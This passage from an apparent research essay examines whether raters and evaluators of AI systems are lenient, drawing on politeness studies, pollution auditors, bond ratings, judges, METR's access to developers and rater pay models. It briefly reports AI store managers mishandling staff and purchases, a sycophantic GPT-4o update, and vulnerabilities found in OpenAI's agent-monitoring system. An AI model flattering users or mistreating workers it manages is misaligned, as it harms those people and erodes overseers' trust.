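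### Why the effect may have disappeared

The original finding may have been a fluke. With ten people in each group, a difference has to be almost a full standard deviation to be statistically significant. An experiment that small will usually miss a modest effect, and will exaggerate any it detects. Heyselaar's experiment was large enough to rule out anything close to the original effect, but its results are still compatible with a politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, which could matter to a developer that compares average satisfaction scores.

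In *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction Overestimated?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested whether people rate a much more sociable machine more kindly when it asks for the ratings itself. They had 107 students at a German military university chat for about a minute and a half about topics such as pets and favourite colours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet asked the students to rate Pepper. On a five-point scale, they rated its likability at 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. None of the differences was statistically significant.

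The chat may have been too pleasant to be a good test of politeness. The students rated its quality above 4 out of 5 on average whichever device collected the ratings, so most of them had little criticism to soften. The experiment was also too small to detect a slight effect.

Heyselaar suspects that the effect was real in the 1990s, when few people had seen a computer do anything sociable, and wore off as computers became familiar. She cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likable with each conversation. If novelty raises ratings, users trying a chatbot for the first time may be more generous than contractors who read its replies all day. The first-time users' ratings would still be honest, because they would like the chatbot more. Heyselaar didn't vary how new the technology was, so novelty is a guess about why two experiments thirty years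 apart gave different results.

Heyselaar also suggests that participants today may assume all computers are connected. If they thought the tutor could see what they typed in the next room, they might have been polite on both machines. The averages fit this explanation, since both of her groups gave about the same rating as the polite group in the original experiment. This is weak evidence, because Dutch students in 2022 might have liked the tutor more than Stanford students did, or used the scale differently. A paper questionnaire would have been a better test, since participants wouldn't expect the tutor to be able to read it. She dropped it because people may answer differently on paper anyway.

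Age may matter too. A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports an effect among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, but none among people aged 18 to 29. Heyselaar's participants were 23 on average, so she may have tested the people least likely to be polite to a computer. The students in the original experiment would now be about fifty, which fits the idea that their generation treats computers differently.

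The preprint suggests that familiarity has made young people less sensitive to a computer's social cues. But most people in their forties have also used computers for decades, so years of use can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps it matters how old people were when they first used one. A replication would also help, because a difference that is strongest in one narrow age band can easily arise by chance.

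### Chatbots

A modern chatbot has many of the human features that the 1990s tutor lacked. It writes "I", remembers what the user said earlier and apologises when the user complains. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, argue that people can still be expected to respond socially to chatbots because chatbots are an emerging technology.

Petrasch and Jucks showed 327 students in German-speaking countries short scenes with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a student asks when the cafeteria closes, gets the wrong time, finds the doors locked and says, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The recorded voice is neutral and nobody has told the chatbot about the locked doors, but participants still tended to expect it to recognise the sarcasm and reply accordingly. About two-thirds had extensive experience with chatbots, so familiarity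 hadn't stopped them from overestimating what a chatbot would understand. But people can overestimate a chatbot's understanding without caring about its feelings, and the study didn't measure whether participants rated it generously.

Other research suggests that people make less effort for a machine when they know it is one. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI created more closeness than humans did in emotional conversations, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. People who rate AI systems nearly always know that they are rating an AI, which should weaken any urge to be polite.

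Young adults may be less sentimental about AI systems than older adults. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, studied how 1,530 American adults responded to a simulated language model. Some versions of the model spoke aloud, and some used "I" instead of "the system". Across these versions, participants aged 18 to 26 were less inclined than older participants to see the model as humanlike. This fits the age difference in the politeness preprint, though Cohn and colleagues studied attitudes and trust, not whether people soften a bad rating.

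Direct tests with recent chatbots are hard to find. Researchers could give two groups the same flawed help from the same model, then have the model ask one group "How did I do?" and give the other group a plain form from the researchers. If the first group gave higher ratings, the researchers could add a third group and tell them that the model would never receive their answers. This would help show whether people were being polite to the model or just reacting to a friendlier question.

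For now, any such effect probably has little influence on training data. A thumbs-up button is more like the plain form than a question from the model, and politeness shouldn't affect a choice between two replies from the same model. The effect could have more influence on satisfaction scores if chatbots asked for ratings during the conversation.

### People who rely on the system

Devoted users can give high ratings without being lenient. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot. Half find it useful and give it a 6 out of 7, while the other half give it a 3 and soon stop using it. The average rating rises from 4.5 to 6 within a month, even though everyone rates honestly and the chatbot hasn't improved. The people who stay may also learn which requests it handles well and so get better answers than newcomers.

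A user who relies on a system may also have stopped checking its answers. She could then miss a mistake that a more suspicious person would catch, and sincerely give a wrong answer the top rating.

Researchers could distinguish this misplaced trust from leniency by planting errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends experiments that measure whether people supervising AI agents detect a planted error. Researchers studying reliance could put a known mistake in a reply, ask users to rate the reply officially, and then ask them privately whether anything was wrong. Users who missed the mistake would have trusted the system too much. Those who noticed it but still gave a high rating might be protecting the system, or they might have thought the mistake unimportant.

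A user is likely to inflate her rating to protect a tool only if she believes the rating could affect what happens to it. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so one person's thumbs-down will almost certainly not get a model withdrawn. But suppose an employee is in a ten-person trial of a coding assistant, and her manager will keep the assistant only if its average score reaches 5. Raising her own score from 5 to 7 would raise the average by 0.2, which could be enough to keep the assistant.

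But reliance can also make people complain more. If the same employee thinks complaining will get faults fixed, she has a stronger reason to report them than someone who rarely uses the assistant. She is more likely to hide a fault if she expects the company to cancel the subscription over it.

Some users find a chatbot useful and are also emotionally attached to it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) examines people's relationships with ChatGPT and with Replika, a companion app, and points to the rise of general-purpose systems that act as both companion and assistant. A person who uses one system for both may not care much whether a competing system writes better code.

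The reaction to GPT-4o's replacement suggests how strong such attachments can be. In August 2025, months after withdrawing the sycophantic update, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. The protest is good evidence that some people valued the model highly. It doesn't show that they had been hiding its faults, because people can sincerely prefer a model that others consider worse.

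Attachment could still distort a comparison between an old model and its replacement, because a user who wants the old model back has a reason to choose its reply even when she thinks the new model's reply is better.

### People who work for an AI manager

Some people have an AI system as their manager. The best-known cases come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, manages a shop in San Francisco, and Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm. Both advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff.

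Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista at the café, has been openly rude about the purchasing done by Mona, the AI that runs it. According to The Standard's *An experimental cafe run by AI opens in Stockholm*, he set up a "wall of shame" for its unnecessary orders, including 10 litres of cooking oil and 15 kilograms of canned tomatoes. He said the pay was good, but that Mona sent him messages at all hours of the night, lost track of his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. He also praised Mona's flexibility and communication, according to GeekWeek's *"Moja szefowa to AI". Mona zarządza kawiarnią w Sztokholmie*. His opinion seems mixed and fairly specific, as honest reviews often are.

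The reports about Luna conflict. In *the first human fired by ai* (2026), a part-time employee told Pirate Wires that working for Luna was "the easiest job I've ever had", partly because his manager was "a damn near non-entity". He was more bothered by how badly Luna ran the shop. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that employees called working under Luna "nauseating" and "disgusting", but doesn't name them. Luna had hired only three people, so even if both accounts are accurate, they are weak evidence of how workers in general would judge an AI manager.

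Luna has already been involved in one dismissal. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its rules. Staff at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have fired the person much sooner.

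These workers probably have less reason to flatter their AI manager, Mona, than the arrangement suggests. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff, guarantees their pay and, according to Fortune (2026), gives them full legal protection. The company says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that Mona's basic instructions included being friendly and easygoing. Andon Labs is running the businesses to find out what goes wrong, so a barista who displays Mona's mistakes is giving his employer useful results.

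The workers made these remarks to journalists, not in an official rating that could affect their jobs. An AI manager in an ordinary company might also be less forgiving. Petersson warned that AI companies are training their models to be tougher and more goal-oriented.

People who take one-off jobs from AI agents have less protection. On RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can search for people by skill, location and hourly rate, workers list a cryptocurrency address for payment. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes how agents book workers through software, and payment stays in escrow until the task is complete. In February 2026, the platform claimed 539,000 registered workers. Its homepage showed a figure of 12,049, which the study interprets as the total number of places for workers across every task posted. On that reading, there were about 45 registered workers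 for each place.

A worker waiting for an AI agent to accept her work might well hesitate to criticise the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* includes reputation manipulation among the problems that researchers still need to study on marketplaces where agents hire people. Published data on how workers rate these agents are hard to find. Researchers could test for leniency by asking some workers to rate an agent before it releases their pay and others afterwards.

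## What happens when evaluators are chosen and paid by those they evaluate?

Researchers don't seem to have measured whether workers flatter the AI agents that pay them, but economists have studied similar arrangements in older industries, such as factories hiring their own pollution auditors and companies paying for their own credit ratings. In the best-studied cases, evaluators favored whoever paid them, strongly in Indian pollution audits but only slightly in American bond ratings. Outside evaluators of AI models often depend on developers more for access than for money, and the best evidence of how this affects them comes from their own written accounts.

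### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

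The rules offered some protection against false reports. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them.

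Duflo and colleagues randomly picked about half of 473 plants and, with the regulator's help, changed the system for them in 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary plants | Reformed plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None that the auditors had been told about | A second team re-measured a random 20% of readings |
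| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees |

The second team came from engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves. It arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

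Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the ordinary plants. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who wanted to pass a dirty plant without attracting attention would report a number in that range.

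The repeat readings included more very low values than the audits did, so the auditors had also made some clean plants look dirtier than they were by reporting figures just under the limit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down such a figure was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. Some of the false reporting therefore came from skipping the work and did not help the client.

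The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. Better auditors joining the reformed system were therefore not the only reason for the improvement. Some misreporting remained. At the reformed plants, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

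The reformed plants also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the ordinary plants, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few ordinary plants with extremely high readings account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those readings are capped.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest audit. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, under 10% were that severe.

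Duflo and colleagues can't credit any single change with these results, because every reformed plant got the whole package. They never tested random assignment alone, so the experiment doesn't show that taking the choice of auditor away from the plant would have been enough. They argue that each change depended on the others. If plants still hired their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with repeat checks. If researchers assigned the auditors but the fee stayed at 24,000 rupees, many auditors couldn't afford to take the measurements.

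Some separate evidence supports paying for accuracy. When the bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary ones. But all the reformed plants got the bonus at the same time, so something else about the second year could have contributed. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because the firms that earned it kept filing more favorable reports for their ordinary clients.

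### Bond ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference to test whether who pays an agency affects its ratings, by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

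While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. This increase lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

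The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, because S&P might have been too strict before. But it raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern would be unlikely if S&P had simply become more accurate. The comparison with Moody's also rules out a general improvement in the bonds.

Ratings may not be neutral when investors pay for them either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so an investor who wants a high yield can benefit from a generous rating. If Fazeli is right, rating agencies try to please whoever pays them, including investors.

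### Stock analysts

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings. They usually work for brokerage houses, which earn commissions when clients trade shares and may also earn fees for helping companies sell new shares. Optimistic forecasts can help brokerages earn both, so an analyst may feel pressure to be optimistic even though the company she judges doesn't pay her.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed roughly 12,000 analysts at about 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They couldn't see what the analysts earned, so they treated a move to a more prestigious house as a reward and a move to a less prestigious one as a penalty. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down.

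Optimism also helped analysts' careers. Among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast higher earnings than their peers were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. When analysts covered shares that their own employer was helping to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

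These figures show who got ahead, but not whether the analysts believed their own forecasts. If brokerage houses promote people who are naturally optimistic, published forecasts will become more optimistic even if nobody lies. A supplier of AI raters could skew its data in the same way by keeping only the raters who agreed with its reviewers, even if those raters were all sincere.

Inexperienced analysts also had a reason to conform. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that they were more likely than experienced analysts to lose their jobs for forecasts that departed from the consensus, even if the forecasts were equally accurate.

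Some analysts may have wanted information more than promotion. Ke and Yu (2006) found a pattern of biased forecasts consistent with analysts trying to please a company's managers to get better access to private information. The pattern appeared whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment banking business, so banking fees can't be the whole explanation. Analysts who depend on managers for access are probably the closest parallel to an AI evaluator who needs a developer's permission to examine its models.

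An evaluator might also hope to work for the company she is judging. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* reports that analysts made relatively optimistic first forecasts of the year and relatively pessimistic last ones for banks that might hire them, but not for banks that were unlikely to. The pessimism may also have been a favour, because a bank looks good when it beats the final forecast.

### When the other side can rate back

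A seller on a trading platform may be able to punish a buyer for a bad review, even though neither employs the other. Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007 to see how this system affected the ratings.

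Bolton and colleagues found strong signs of retaliation by sellers. When both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day. A buyer who expected this had a reason to leave no rating, and two-thirds of the users in one dataset had a perfect record. An earlier study that Bolton and colleagues cite estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions.

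In 2005, RentACoder, a site where people hired programmers, tried to stop retaliation by giving each side two weeks to rate the other without seeing the other's rating. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, so people were evidently reciprocating ratings much less often. But the average rating didn't change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings. If fear of retaliation had been greatly inflating ratings on this site, the average should have dropped.

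eBay chose a different solution. It kept the old ratings and let buyers add a more detailed rating of the seller, which the seller couldn't answer with one of her own. This protects buyers because a seller has only one way to retaliate on the site. An AI developer can't give an evaluator a bad rating on a website, but it can refuse to let her examine the next model.

### Outside evaluators of AI models

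METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews developers' safety claims. Its *Featured Research* page says that METR takes no payment for this work, but that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. METR therefore wouldn't lose a fee by giving a harsh verdict, but it could lose the access it needs for its next study.

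Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they used internally and read unpublished evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report covering all four. METR (2026) says the companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. It sent them a draft for their information a week before publication, but did not seek their approval.

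METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the project and smaller decisions. For instance, it offered companies a "silent exit option" and had a fairly high bar for objecting when a company wanted something removed. In some cases it chose not to make an unflattering claim.

This is unusually direct evidence that dependence can influence an evaluator, because METR itself describes the influence. But it doesn't show that METR's overall verdicts were lenient. Leaving out a criticism may be good judgment if it is minor or poorly supported, but would mislead readers if it is important. Few evaluators publish this much about their own compromises, so METR's disclosure doesn't suggest that it is more compromised than others.

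METR has also published findings that a developer probably didn't want. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of AI systems automating AI research and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey about how people used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

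Anthropic expanded METR's access in October, after METR had criticised it, and METR published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting by early November. But METR is well known, and dropping it would have looked bad. A small, little-known group might not have the same protection.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. Later that month several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House supporting independent outside evaluation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, this oversight is voluntary and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine and publish.

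On 15 October, Anthropic announced the terms of access for METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access.

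| Level | What evaluators can examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | A narrow question, such as one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic has to approve it |
| Second | More information | Evaluators decide, but Anthropic can require limited redactions |
| Third, used by METR | Nearly everything an employee on a risk team can see | Much the same as the second level |

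Evaluators at the second and third levels can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed, but Anthropic can refuse to let those at the first level publish. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. This offer could encourage careful work, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which could discourage criticism.

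Anthropic may have wanted stricter terms at first. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company had since become more open. Some trade secrets also matter for safety, so a redaction can both protect a company's intellectual property and hide a risk.

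Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by owning no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. But Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will directly fund an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture seems not to meet this requirement, unless payment for the evaluation itself doesn't count as funding. Anthropic has acknowledged that the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting aren't settled.

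Accenture could lose more than an evaluation fee if it displeased Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR separately proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. These proposals would help outsiders notice when an evaluator had been kept from something important, but the developer would still choose the evaluator.

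Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose its inspectors or send one away for being too critical. Critics quoted by CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compare the present system to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis.

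OpenAI's pledge was less advanced by mid-October. The company said in a post quoted by CNBC that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details within weeks. It was already letting some outsiders test its systems. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks examining OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

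Outside evaluators also rely on employees to tell them what is happening inside a company. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. But if employees become more guarded, even an evaluator with no stake in pleasing the company could miss a problem.

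CNBC reports that developers are turning to small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and that most evaluators are nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money was part of the problem, because nobody has settled who will pay for this work. A nonprofit must either find other funding or accept developers' money, which creates the same conflict of interest that the auditors in Gujarat had.

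The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released the model in June 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that year for access to major new models before and after release. Because these testers are publicly funded, they don't need developers' fees, but they still have a reason to please a developer that gives them access voluntarily.

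### How much this says about contractors

These cases resemble the work of outside evaluators more than that of contractors who compare chatbot replies. A plant in Gujarat bought an audit to satisfy a regulator, and a company bought a bond rating to reassure investors, so both could benefit from a falsely good verdict. A developer that buys preference data mostly uses it to train its own models, and false praise makes those models worse. It has much more reason to want leniency when it will show the verdict to the public or a government.

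Contractors also know less about whom their ratings could please. The auditors knew which plant they were measuring, and S&P knew which company was paying. A contractor who doesn't know whose model she is rating can't favour its maker. If she does know, she still gains nothing by favouring one of two replies from the same model. She is more likely to worry about her reviewer at the supplier, who may want high marks, low marks or quick work.

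The supplier's position is perhaps more like the auditor's, since the client chooses it, pays it and can replace it. If the client checks the data against its own answer key, the supplier will probably push its raters to match the key, whether or not the key favours the model.

The measurements that auditors skipped in Gujarat may be more relevant to contract raters than the favours they did for clients. An auditor who earned 24,000 rupees for a job that cost 40,000 could write down a plausible number instead of measuring, and a Telus rater with five minutes to check a three-hour video faces a similar temptation. Even without knowing who the client is, she can choose the answer that seems least likely to prompt a second look.

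The repeat checks are harder to copy in AI rating. The engineering colleges measured the same chimneys and drains, so an auditor who measured honestly could expect to come close to their readings. When a contractor judges whether a reply sounds patronising, the check is usually another person's opinion, so paying her to match it could encourage her to guess what that person thinks.

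## Do replaceable raters face less pressure or more?

Being easy to replace could make a rater freer to criticise or more afraid to do so. Interchangeable raters take tasks from a pool, and their verdicts don't affect who gets the next task, which should reduce approval pressure. Disposable raters work for someone who can drop them without giving reasons or hearing an appeal, which should increase it. Many contractors are probably both, since a supplier that can send a task to any of a thousand people can also do without any one of them.

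Nobody seems to have compared AI raters who are easy to replace with those who are hard to replace. The most useful evidence comes from American judges, who changed their sentences to keep their jobs, but apparently only where the voters who controlled those jobs were likely to notice.

### From $12 to nothing, or to $30

An auditor who visits the same factory every year gets to know its managers and may hope they will ask for her again. A rater who scores one reply and then gets an unrelated reply from the pool has no relationship to protect. If someone does influence her, the effect is also smaller. When one rater in a thousand adds a point to every score, the average rises by a thousandth of a point. A developer's only outside evaluator could change the whole verdict.

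In the earlier example, the approval pressure on a rater was $12 per item, which is her extra chance of a bad mark for an honest answer (0.2) times the chance of removal (0.02) times the job premium ($3,000). If the supplier assigns tasks at random and checks only whether she read the whole reply and explained her score, an honest verdict no longer adds to her chance of a bad mark. The first factor is then zero, so the pressure is also zero, even if she needs the job as much as before.

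Random assignment alone wouldn't achieve this. If a reviewer still compares each verdict with his own opinion, a rater in the pool has the same $12 incentive to guess that opinion.

How easily a rater can be replaced affects the chance of removal. A supplier that needs weeks to find and train a replacement will probably tolerate a few bad marks. It can be much stricter if hundreds of applicants are waiting, especially if it doesn't pay them for taking the entry test. If the chance of removal for each bad mark rises from 2% to 5%, the pressure rises from $12 to $30, which a rater with no other job would find hard to resist.

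Evidence from stock analysts offers some support for the idea that replaceable raters face more pressure. Inexperienced analysts lost their jobs for departing from the consensus more often than experienced ones did, and an analyst without a reputation is presumably easier to replace.

Raters who are easily replaced may also keep quiet about problems with the work itself, such as a guideline that rewards the wrong answer. The rater in Texas, for example, kept quiet about disturbing material. But a rater who is afraid to complain to a manager may still rate a chatbot harshly.

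### Judges who need votes

In most American states, trial judges must win votes to stay in office. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania during the 1990s. Judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. Judges about to face the vote gave sentences roughly three to four months longer than judges who had just won one, a difference of 24% to 37% of the median sentence.

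The pressure made judges harsher because voters were more likely to hear about sentences that seemed too light, which police unions, victims' families and reporters can easily publicise. Overly heavy sentences attract less attention because nearly every convict claims to have received one. Huber and Gordon estimate that even the judges with the harshest tendencies added more than two months to their sentences as the vote approached. They found the same pattern when they compared each judge only with herself at other times, so the departure of lenient judges doesn't fully explain it.

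North Carolina's system is a closer test of interchangeability. Its superior court judges move to a different district every six months, under a rule from 1868 meant to stop local people from gaining influence over them. But only the voters in a judge's home district decide whether she keeps her job. *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* (Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues, 2019) compares how judges sentenced at home and away, using 343,776 decisions from 1998 to 2010.

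About a year before a contested election, judges' sentences in their home districts were around 30 days longer than usual, an increase of roughly 10%. When the same judges heard cases in another district, their sentences didn't change significantly. Incumbents won only 44% of contested elections, so the judges had good reason to worry about losing wherever they were working. Their sentences didn't rise even when that other district was holding its own contested election, so the atmosphere around an election can't explain the increase at home.

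These judges needed their jobs just as much when they were away from home, but the voters who controlled those jobs were less likely to notice the sentences they gave there. This fits the idea that pressure disappears when someone can't lose her job over an honest verdict, however much she would hate to lose it. Applied to raters, it suggests that a supplier could keep even a rater who badly needs the work honest if her verdicts never influenced decisions about her work. However, ruling publicly on a stranger's freedom may call for more independence than scoring a chatbot's tone.

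Abrams and colleagues point out that rotation also has a drawback, because voters can't hold a judge to account for sentences they never hear about. Similarly, a supplier that ignored verdicts completely couldn't spot a rater who chose them at random.

The chance of removal seems to matter too. In North Carolina, sentences didn't rise before elections in which the judge had no opponent. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, punishment, and politics*, found that sentences rose by around 10% before elections in Washington State, but Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, found no such change in several other states. Dippel and Poyker attribute the difference to how competitive judicial elections are in each state.

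Pennsylvania fits this explanation less well, because its judges became harsher even though they had no opponents. Huber and Gordon cite a survey of 645 judges in ten states with such votes, which concluded that the votes influenced judges' behaviour even though few judges lost. A single notorious case could end a career, and judges may respond more to that possibility than to how unlikely it is. Raters who don't know why a colleague disappeared from a project might respond the same way to the possibility of being removed.

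### Why higher pay can buy more conformity

The sooner a rater could find something as good, the less she would lose if the supplier dropped her. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, model the whole labour market around this point. In their model, workers would rather not make an effort, and employers catch slackers only some of the time. If a worker could immediately get an equally good job, dismissal would be no punishment and everyone would slack.

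Each firm therefore tries to pay more than its rivals, so that its workers have something to lose. All the firms do this, so none of them ends up paying more than the others, but at the higher wage they hire fewer people. The resulting unemployment is what makes dismissal costly. A worker makes an effort only if

**weekly chance of being caught × loss from dismissal ≥ weekly cost of the effort**

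The loss from dismissal is the job premium. Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture notes, gives a formula for it. Leaving out interest, which is negligible over a few weeks, it comes to

**job premium = weekly advantage of the job / (weekly chance of finding another + weekly chance that this one ends anyway)**

A rater who would be $300 a week worse off without the job, and who has a one in ten chance each week of finding a similar one, has a premium of $300 / 0.1, or $3,000. If rating work were plentiful and she could expect to find another job in two weeks, the premium would fall to $600 and the pressure from $12 to $2.40. A rater who is easy to replace may therefore face little pressure when other jobs are easy to find. Unemployment benefits also reduce the pressure, because she loses less income between jobs.

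In the model, employers check effort, so higher pay gives workers more reason to work hard. A rating supplier may instead check whether a rater agrees with a reviewer, in which case higher pay gives her more reason to agree. Suppose the supplier raises pay by $10 an hour for someone who works 29 hours a week, and other employers don't follow. Her weekly advantage rises from $300 to $590, her premium from $3,000 to $5,900, and the pressure from $12 to almost $24 per item. If the supplier checked her ratings against answers known to be correct, the same raise would give her more reason to be accurate.

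In the model, pressure falls when the work is about to end. Suppose the client will probably cancel the disposable rater's project next week whatever she does. If that reduces her premium to $300, the pressure on her falls from $30 to $3, and she can speak freely about the replies.

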